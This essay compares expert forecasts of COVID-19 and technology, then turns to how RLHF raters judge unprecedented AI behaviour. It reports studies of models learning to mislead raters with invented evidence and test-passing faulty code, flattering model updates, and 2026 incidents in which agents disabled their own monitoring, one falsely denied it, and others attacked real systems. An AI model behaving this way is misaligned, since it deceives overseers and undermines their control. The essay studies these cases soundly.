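The people who misjudged language models had little in common with the officials who misjudged how COVID-19 spreads, but readers can compare their judgments on the same few traits. The cases below were chosen because they are well documented, not at random, so the table is only suggestive evidence of which traits matter.

| Case | Kind of judgment | Time horizon | Match of expertise | Method | Stated uncertainty | Result |
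|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings on cables, 1973–79 | Importance | Decades | Close on policy, not on history | Labels for urgency and secrecy | None | Far better than chance, but mostly false alarms |
| Internet commentators, 1990–98 | Consequences | 1 to 30 years | Close on technology, loose on society | Current trends and faults | Little | Capabilities held, timing and social effects often failed |
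| Expert surveys on life in 2020 | Consequences | 9 to 15 years | Mixed | Votes on scenarios | None | 2 of 8 majorities clearly held |
| Shirky, Gladwell and Morozov on social media | Mechanism, consequences | Open | Partial | Theory and examples | Little | Mechanisms mostly held, overall effects unsettled |
| Report 9's fatality rate for Great Britain | Number | Present | Close | Early data adjusted for age | Range | Held |
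| Ioannidis's 10,000 American deaths | Number | Months | Close | Early data and a guess about spread | Range for the fatality rate only | Failed |
| British experts on deaths in 2020 | Number | 9 months | Mixed | Individual judgment | 75% ranges | Too low, with ranges too narrow |
| American panel on deaths in 2020 | Number | 7 to 10 months | Close | Pooled judgment | Full probabilities | Too low, but the intervals held the total |
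| WHO on airborne spread | Mechanism | Present | Partial | Inherited assumption | None | Failed |
| Psychologists on social change | Consequences | 6 months to 1 year | Partial | Mostly intuition | Confidence ratings | No better than chance |
| Forecasters on AI benchmarks, 2021–22 | Number | 1 to 4 years | Mixed | Trends and judgment | Probabilities | Mostly far too low |
| Critics of language models, 2021–23 | Mechanism, consequences | Open | Close or partial | Arguments from how models work | Little | Practical warnings held, claimed limits on ability failed |

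With so few cases, a trait can easily seem to matter when it doesn't. A trait that matched each result only as often as a coin toss would still match at least nine of the twelve about 7% of the time. With seven such traits, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41%. Where larger studies exist, they are therefore a better guide than the table.

### Kind of claim and time horizon

In most of these cases, people judged what a technology could do, or how deadly a virus was, better than they judged the effects on society. But forecasts of AI benchmark scores and total COVID-19 deaths were much too low, even though these were also measurable.

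*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found that accuracy differed widely even among types of technology. The study collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, usually scoring it 0 or 1 but sometimes giving partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armor and vehicles.

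An older review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), found a similar pattern. Albright had a panel rate the 100 forecasts from 1967 that Paul Krugman later used as evidence that technology disappoints. The panel judged fewer than half of all the forecasts good and timely, compared with about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright suggests computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

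Despite both results, forecasters still have reason to be careful about computing. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived fifteen years earlier, so their method could not detect the main mistake of AI forecasters, which was to expect progress too late. They also did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, so they measured precision but not recall, in the terms used for the diplomats' cables. They call this omission a profound limitation.

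Time horizon has more consistent support. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time horizon. The longer forecasts did worse even though this rule gave them more room for error, allowing six years for a 20-year forecast but only a year and a half for a five-year one.

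The 14% and the 0.76 are compatible because Fye and colleagues required roughly the right date, whereas the army scientists asked only whether something existed by a deadline. As with the internet commentators, people may be fairly good at judging what will come but poor at judging when.

A short forecasting horizon doesn't help much when people don't know the present situation. The WHO was wrong about how the virus was spreading that week, and the psychologists surveyed in late 2020 were wrong about the previous six months.

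### Expertise in the exact question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasters for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism for almost twenty years. According to Collins's piece of the same name, they rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, from 0 to 10. Accounts of the study give the number of forecasts as 28,000 or more than 82,000, probably because some count each question once and others count all three ratings.

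According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), the book showed that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that they had trouble beating simple base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. It did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often summarize it that way. Thinking style mattered more than specialty. Experts who explained most things with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily.

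The 2023 study scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. One possible reason is that a nuclear program needs particular materials and equipment, which a specialist knows how to look for, while the breakup of a country has no similar list of requirements. Tetlock and colleagues stress that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed, so these findings are tentative.

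Subject expertise went with better forecasts in some cases but not in others. British experts clearly beat the public at forecasting COVID-19 deaths, but psychologists were no better than the public at forecasting social change. In the later tournaments, having published on a subject explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

Experts often went wrong on a part of the question outside their specialty. Robert Metcalfe understood the internet's weak points but misjudged how investors would respond, and the doctors who advised the WHO knew a great deal about infection but less about how particles move through air. This pattern is easy to find afterwards, because almost any failed judgment involves something the expert had not studied. It is more useful to check, when the judgment is made, which steps of the argument the expert has worked on.

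### Data, base rates and analogies

Social scientists who used past data in the 2020 tournaments beat the public, but those who relied on intuition or theory did not. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were more accurate overall, though the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

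Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped run as part of forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The organizers randomly chose some volunteers to receive about an hour of training, which included how to start from a base rate. Over four years, trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones, a difference that can't be due to better forecasters choosing to take the training. But most questions looked only one to six months ahead and concerned familiar kinds of events such as elections and conflicts.

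Base rates badly misled people about vaccines, symptomless spread and AI's progress in mathematics. A base rate is an analogy with many earlier events instead of one, so it can mislead in the same way as Clay Shirky's comparison of Tehran with Leipzig, because the new event may differ in the respect that matters.

The most useful check is whether anyone has both the means and a strong reason to change whatever produced the old rate, as governments did with vaccines. David Clark used this kind of argument to correctly predict that local languages would spread online, even though he had no base rate.

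Even a correct base rate needs careful arithmetic over a long period. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of starting each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts, adding up the yearly chances to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%.

### Why two reviewers disagree about futurists

The programmer Dan Luu scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that nearly all the predictions had failed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Other futurists' predictions were too vague to score. Luu blames the futurists' habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and their failure to learn from earlier mistakes. Tetlock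 similarly found that "hedgehogs", experts who rely on one big idea, forecast less accurately than experts who draw on many.

For comparison, Luu looked at people with deep knowledge of their field. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders predicted the future of the internet well in the 1990s. But Luu chose these people because they were already known to have been right. Steve Ballmer later had equally good information at Microsoft but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

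Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* is more favorable. Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable funder, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He wanted to know whether the record of past futurists was a reason to dismiss such claims. The research group Arb collected predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column below shows the results when every ambiguous prediction or near miss is counted as a failure.

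| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's success rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Near misses therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two reviewers' results. The reviewers studied different people, and Luu rejects many predictions Arb marked correct, such as statements that something "may well" happen.

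Kurzweil's case allows a more direct comparison, because both reviewers discuss the same volunteers' ratings of 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019. Of all the ratings, 12% were "true". Luu objects that volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so this figure gives some predictions more weight than others. If the ratings for each prediction are averaged, only three predictions round to "true". But averaging is harsh, since one or two low ratings can stop a prediction from rounding to the top score.

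The reviewers also mean different things by a good record. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make predictions that are not obvious and often come true, while Luu asks whether anyone should rely on such predictions. A success rate of 45% could support either reviewer's view, because nobody knows how an ordinary reader of the time would have scored on the same list. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past long-range forecasts usually lack such a baseline and a stated level of confidence. Very few studies could show which traits had made forecasts accurate.

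### Stated uncertainty

Several of the most certain statements turned out to be wrong, including the WHO's "FACT", Metcalfe's "catastrophically collapse" and Noam Chomsky's "always". This is partly because a certain statement can be wrong in more ways than a cautious one, and a forecast that something may happen can't be wrong at all.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock called overconfidence the major finding of his 2005 book. Experts can be overconfident even when asked for a range, as British experts were when they gave too narrow a range for COVID-19 deaths. Lower confidence does not guarantee accuracy, since psychologists were less confident than the public about social change but were right no more often.

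Larger reviews offer little evidence on whether cautious forecasts held up better than bold ones. Kott and Perconti, for example, changed every "it is possible that" to "will" before scoring, so they could not compare the two. On the present evidence, complete certainty about a new event is a warning sign, but stating a probability mainly makes a judgment easier to check.

### Pooling and the mpox outbreak

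Pooling has a mathematical guarantee behind it. For any set of forecasts of a number,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose three people forecast 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000 deaths, and 40,000 people die. The average forecast is 30,000, which is 10,000 too low. Two of the three people were wrong by 20,000 and the other by 30,000. The squared error of the average forecast can't be larger than the average of the individuals' squared errors, and the more the forecasts differ, the smaller it is by comparison. The best individual forecast may still be more accurate than the average. If everyone makes the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it.

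When mpox, a disease related to smallpox, broke out in 2022, forecasters could apply what they had learned from COVID-19. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,275 forecasts collected from 442 people on the site Metaculus. Four of the six questions were about numbers of cases or the places that would report them by July 1.

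As with COVID-19, most people underestimated the size of the outbreak. The value they thought most likely tended to be close to the latest published count, even though the counts were still rising. The pooled forecast still beat three simple statistical models at two to eight weeks ahead, but a model that assumed no change did better at one week ahead.

The website's design may partly explain why the forecasts did well. On several questions, people entered their forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number instead of adding to it. This may have given high numbers more probability than the forecasters intended, and the high numbers turned out to be right. But the pooled forecasts were not always sensible. A week before the deadline, they gave a 10% chance that Canada would report 38 cases or fewer, when it had already reported 260.

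So experience of one outbreak did not remove the tendency to forecast too low in the next. Low forecasts were understandable, since earlier mpox outbreaks had been far smaller and this one was spreading in new ways. The study is also weak evidence on whether practice helps specialists. McAndrew and colleagues invited experts in disease modeling, but only one reported taking part, and nobody compared people who had forecast COVID-19 with people who had not.

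### An institution's default assumption

The WHO's mistake about airborne spread lasted because officials demanded strong proof that the virus spread through the air and hardly any for another route of infection. The State Department had a milder version of the same problem when it labeled its messages. It treated secrecy as a sign of importance and classed a message about hiring gay people as routine administration.

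It is hard to say how often such defaults cause errors, because people investigate assumptions that fail but rarely notice the many that work, and no larger study has compared the two. An institution can also depart from a default it inherits, as the CDC did in its early advice on respirators. A reader can still ask what evidence an institution has for its starting assumption, and whether that assumption would pass the test the institution sets for the alternative.

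### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses. In a 2009 joint paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

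Chess players work under rules that never change, and a bad move soon loses them a piece. Experienced firefighters have seen many similar fires, and they quickly find out whether a floor will hold. Someone who predicts political events ten years ahead has neither stable patterns to learn from nor quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that these conditions are present, because people can feel just as sure when they have learned nothing useful.

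An unprecedented event tends to lack both conditions. Nobody knows which signs matter, and the event may be over by the time feedback arrives. Officials also change the outcome when they act on a forecast. But some parts of the event may be familiar. COVID-19 was new, but epidemiologists had often estimated death rates from incomplete data, and engineers knew how small particles behave in a closed room. Their judgments on those parts deserved more trust than anyone's view of how the pandemic would change society.

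### Telling good dissenters from bad ones

Even if these traits went with better judgments, knowing them might not help anyone during the next crisis. In the spring of 2020, Lidia Morawska and John Ioannidis were both distinguished scientists who said that health authorities were acting on poor evidence. Morawska was right about airborne spread, while Ioannidis's illustration of 10,000 American deaths was far too low. The differences between them are easy to list now, but a reader at the time also had to assess hundreds of other dissenters.

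Even with a good test, most of the dissenters that reader picked out would be wrong. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people who contradict the authorities are right, and that 80% of those who are right have some sign of quality, such as expertise in the exact question, compared with 20% of those who are wrong. Then 4 people who are right and 19 who are wrong will have the sign, so only 17% of the people with it are right. These figures are invented, but the same thing happened with the diplomats' cables. Even so, a 17% chance that a dissenter is right can justify a precaution as easy as opening a window.

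Testing an argument may work better than judging the person who makes it. In April 2020, a reader could have noticed that the WHO applied unequal standards of proof. Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 deaths depended on the virus infecting only 1% of Americans, and a reader could have asked what would stop it there. Neither check required knowing the outcome. But the checks come from only two cases, one dissenter who was right and one who was wrong. Nobody has applied them to every dissenter of that spring to see how many bad arguments would have passed.

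Debate does not reliably resolve disagreements either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months of the 2022 tournament trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

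Past results are the best-tested way to identify good judges in advance. In the Good Judgment Project, about 70% of each year's superforecasters, the top 2% of participants, stayed in that group the following year, which would be almost impossible by luck. But skill on short-term political questions did not carry over well to AI, where superforecasters' 2022 predictions were less accurate than those of specialists.

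A record based on rare events can also depend on a few chance outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the nuclear forecasts in their study as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### Which predictors have the most support

This section lists the predictors by how well the evidence supports them, not by how much difference they make. Pooling comes first because it has a mathematical basis and has worked in several separate studies. The last two have little evidence beyond the cases themselves.

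| Rank | Predictor of a better judgment | Strength of support | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An average of independent views | Strong | Everyone may make the same mistake. |
| 2 | A short time horizon | Strong for forecasts of the same thing | People can be wrong about the present. |
| 3 | Relevant data and base rates | Fairly strong, with some evidence from randomized training | People may change whatever produced the old rate. |
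| 4 | A claim about capability or a measurable quantity, not social effects | Moderate | Forecasters badly underestimated AI and COVID-19 deaths. |
| 5 | Expertise in the exact question | Moderate, and it varies by subject | The answer may depend on something the expert has not studied. |
| 6 | Openly stated uncertainty | Weak | Ranges are often too narrow, and vague caution can't fail. |
| 7 | No reliance on an institution's untested default | Weak, mainly from one well-documented case | Many defaults are right. |

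## Human feedback on AI behaviour no one has seen before

Companies that build AI systems also depend on judgments made before the outcome is known. They show people examples of what a system has written or done, ask which they prefer, and train the system on the answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions. Many raters judge familiar things, such as whether a recipe is clear. But AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, now do things nobody has had to judge before, so their raters are in much the same position as epidemiologists in March 2020.

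### How ratings become training

A rater usually sees two outputs, A and B, that answer the same request, and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each output a score, r. The scores imply a probability that a rater will prefer A, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

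The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If three-quarters of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1. The gap is the same whether they prefer A because it is better or because they have all missed the same error in it.

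The AI system then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds that score well more common. Training therefore applies a rater's contemporaneous judgment repeatedly, to outputs the rater never saw. The reward model's scores directly change the system's behaviour, whereas readers could ignore Clifford Stoll's column about the internet.

When a computer can check an answer, as it can with many mathematical problems, companies can reward correct answers directly. They rely most on human ratings when no such check exists, which is often the case in new situations.

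### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters can't easily tell whether an output is right. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and were allowed to run it.

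The researchers compared ratings of each model before and after RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and one on the public's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because their raters relied on simple tests too.

| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
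|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved the models' answers more often, although the answers had become hardly any more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they had not become lazy.

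After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters tended to write. In one example, a faulty program passed every test its rater tried but only 27% of the full set. The attempt by the model before RLHF at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test, so the rater rejected it.

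When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the answers improved and misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not the training method. However, the models were small and from 2023, and raters with more time might have caught more errors.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in early trials had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

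### Programmers who felt faster

Raters can also misjudge work they have done themselves. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

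The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards they thought AI had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of about 38%.

The programmers recorded how long each task took, but nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't see the slowdown from any single task. Even in hindsight, they got the direction of the change wrong, as many psychologists did when they looked back on the first months of the pandemic. A programmer rating the assistant at the end of the trial would probably have praised it for saving time.

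The slowdown may no longer exist. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR called the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than its 2025 trial had found.

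Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from Anthropic's own figures that AI coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. It cites data on 22,000 programmers whose individual gains had lasted, but whose bugs and review time had grown several times faster than the gains. A programmer who rates an assistant on how quickly it produced the code will miss much of this extra work, because it falls to colleagues later.

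People's impressions of AI behaviour already serve as evidence about safety. Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

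### Outcomes nobody can ever know

Researchers could eventually measure the truth in all these cases, but Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied a case where they can't. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors must judge whether they could wake up. If the doctors see no hope, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies, so nobody can find out whether the doctors were right.

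Of 2,676 patients at one American hospital, 1,650 had died after such a withdrawal. A developer training an AI system to predict recovery has to decide what to do with their data. The researchers tried ten methods, including leaving these patients out, assuming every withdrawal was correct, and using the opinions of 38 leading specialists who had reviewed the cases.

All ten systems did almost equally well on the patients whose outcomes were known. On the usual measure, the chance of ranking a random patient who recovered above a random one who did not, they scored between 0.92 and 0.93. But their predictions for the patients whose outcomes were unknown differed sharply. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support. The system based on the most hopeful specialist's opinion put 0.6% of these patients at or below that threshold, compared with 52% for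 the system based on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct. For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one system gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another gave more than 10%.

A good score on cases with known answers therefore doesn't show which system to trust on the rest. Agreement between specialists doesn't show this either, because they can share the same unfounded pessimism. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers train systems to predict something people can check, such as how specialists have judged similar patients.

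The same gap appears whenever someone stops an AI agent mid-task. If a supervisor halts an agent that seems about to delete important files, nobody sees whether it would have deleted them. A company that counts every halted action as dangerous makes the same assumption as a hospital that counts every withdrawal as correct.

### Agent incidents still awaiting a verdict

In 2026, AI companies had to make several such judgments about their own agents. On October 20, OpenAI said two agents working on routine coding tasks had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one had turned off alerts to the security team, and the other had removed a monitor and then falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".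 Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not count the incidents among its most severe.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test connected to the internet. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had acted wrongly but "within a narrow scope", because they had kept to the exercises they were given. It thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that summer, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report*. That too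 happened in a cyber test, with some safety filters off, so it is little help in judging Anthropic's claim about ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that, when staff began using it, failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access. It noted that every step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A rater who sees such a sequence one step at a time would therefore approve every step.

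These companies have the best access to the evidence, but also a commercial interest in mild verdicts. "Benign" and "narrow" may turn out to be accurate, but as of December 2026 it is too early to know, as it was for the fatality estimates in March 2020. The wording of these judgments doesn't show whether they will hold up.

### Rating after the consequences

If raters judge badly because they can't see what will follow, one remedy is to show them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot advise customers choosing between products. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, when the rating depends on what the customer expects from the product, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In the new method, a separate program simulates what happens after the purchase, and the customer rates the chatbot afterwards. The chatbot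 can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, because the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

An AI system played the customer during training, but the researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Participants were looking for a product with a certain feature, such as a very high-resolution screen. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether the product had the feature.

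| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions that people regretted | 64% | 23% |

Customers who bought nothing scored zero for the value of their decision, so customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. Their first ratings did not show this, and a company that looked only at those ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good.

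This is strong evidence that the method works when a simulator can get the facts right. In the shop, the simulator only needed to look up whether the screen had the right resolution. Liang and colleagues correctly point out that a simulator's errors give the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone, but those errors will still mislead raters. Suppose someone in March 2020 had built a simulator on the assumption that COVID-19 spread only through falling droplets. It would have shown nobody catching the virus in a closed room with well-spaced chairs, and raters would have approved advice to keep the windows shut.

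Showing raters the outcome can also cause outcome bias. A rater may mark down sound advice to have a heart operation because the simulated patient died. Over many cases this can even out if simulated patients die as often as real patients do from the operation. But for an unprecedented event, nobody knows how often the bad outcome should occur in the simulation.

### Separate questions and stated confidence

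A rater's single score for how bad an incident was combines several judgments, some of which can hold up much better in hindsight than others. OpenAI's account of its agents is easier to assess one part at a time.

| Question | OpenAI's answer in October 2026 | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: what happened? | Agents weakened their own monitoring, and one denied it. | Computer records, which already exist |
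| Mechanism: why? | Perhaps "benign" over-persistence. | Repeating the task with different instructions |
| Importance: how serious is it? | Not among the most severe incidents. | Whether similar behavior later causes serious harm |
| Advice: what should the company do? | Make monitoring harder to disable. | Whether later agents still manage to disable it |

The advice makes sense whether the agents were overeager or something worse, much as advice to keep a distance made sense whether the virus traveled in droplets or aerosols. A company could therefore train its models on the facts and the advice now, without settling why the agents acted as they did.

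Asking about speed and value separately produces different answers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers early in the year. Their median estimates were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thinks people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but matter less, such as building an elegant display for their data. The answers were also sensitive to wording, as two phrasings that should have produced the same answer did not.

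Even when raters are asked about each quality of an answer separately, one quality can affect how they judge another. In 2023, Tom Hosking and two colleagues asked raters to mark specific faults in AI-written answers, including factual errors. The raters noticed fewer factual errors when the answer sounded more assertive.

Asking raters how sure they are would let a company give doubtful ratings less influence. If a rater is 75% sure that A is better, the company can train the reward model to score A 1.1 points higher than B, instead of pushing the scores as far apart as possible. This helps only if raters know when they are likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters expressed complete confidence in more wrong answers to the reading questions after RLHF. When judging programs, which they knew to be difficult, they more often said they were 75% sure.

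Those figures may exaggerate the raters' confidence because of how the researchers paid them. For each program, a rater who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, one who claimed to be 75% sure earned $4 or $2, and one who claimed to have no idea earned $2. A rater who truly had no idea would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by admitting it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. A company that wants raters to report their confidence honestly should pay them by a rule that rewards it, such as the Brier score.

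### Dated ratings, written principles and AI helpers

A company can also save each rating with its date and the evidence the rater had, then ask for a new rating when more evidence is available. METR wants to do something similar by surveying the same people again. In 2026 the median respondent expected to be producing 2.5 times as much value with AI by March 2027 as without it. METR could compare that forecast with what respondents report then, though both would be self-reports. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine the published work of two of them, and both had overstated their gains.

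Re-rating also has the usual problems of hindsight. The second rater should give a verdict before seeing the first rater's, and the company should choose in advance which cases to revisit. If it revisits only those that ended badly, it will learn about harmful actions that raters approved but not about harmless ones they wrongly rejected. The new ratings will often arrive after the company has replaced the model, though they could still improve the reward model for the next one.

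Some companies rely less on judgments of individual cases and more on written principles. In 2022 Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai published Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system compares two outputs against a short list of principles and its choices train the reward model. The researchers still used human raters to evaluate the resulting assistant, and the raters found it less harmful than one trained on human ratings and about as helpful.

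A principle can cover cases that the people who wrote it never imagined, and outsiders can read it and object. But a bad principle does more damage than a bad verdict, because it applies everywhere. For decades, doctors were misled by the principle that a disease should be treated as not airborne until every other route had been excluded. Principles also need interpreting. According to ABC News, OpenAI's agents considered whether they should preserve the monitoring, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

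Raters can also get help from AI. Wen and colleagues list several methods, such as having an AI break a task into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticize an answer or debate another AI. They note that researchers had seldom checked whether these methods catch subtle, misleading errors.

The results so far are promising. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. When agents do something new, there may be no text to quote. An AI helper may also share the blind spots of the system it is checking, especially if the same company trained both on the same ratings.

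### Weighting ratings by how often they survive

Suppose a company keeps dated ratings for several years and finds that some kinds survive more often than others. It could then give the reliable kinds more weight. If a kind of rating survives with probability p, and raters make their mistakes independently, the right weight is the logarithm of the odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In a hypothetical example, one kind of rating holds up in hindsight 85% of the time and another 55% of the time. Their weights are ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.73 and ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20, so one rating of the first kind counts as much as nearly nine of the second.

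If one reliable rater prefers output A and eight less reliable raters prefer B, a simple vote favors B by eight to one. Weighting the votes gives 1.73 − (8 × 0.20) ≈ 0.13 in favor of A, which means a 53% chance that A is better. A ninth vote for B from a less reliable rater would shift the odds in B's favor.

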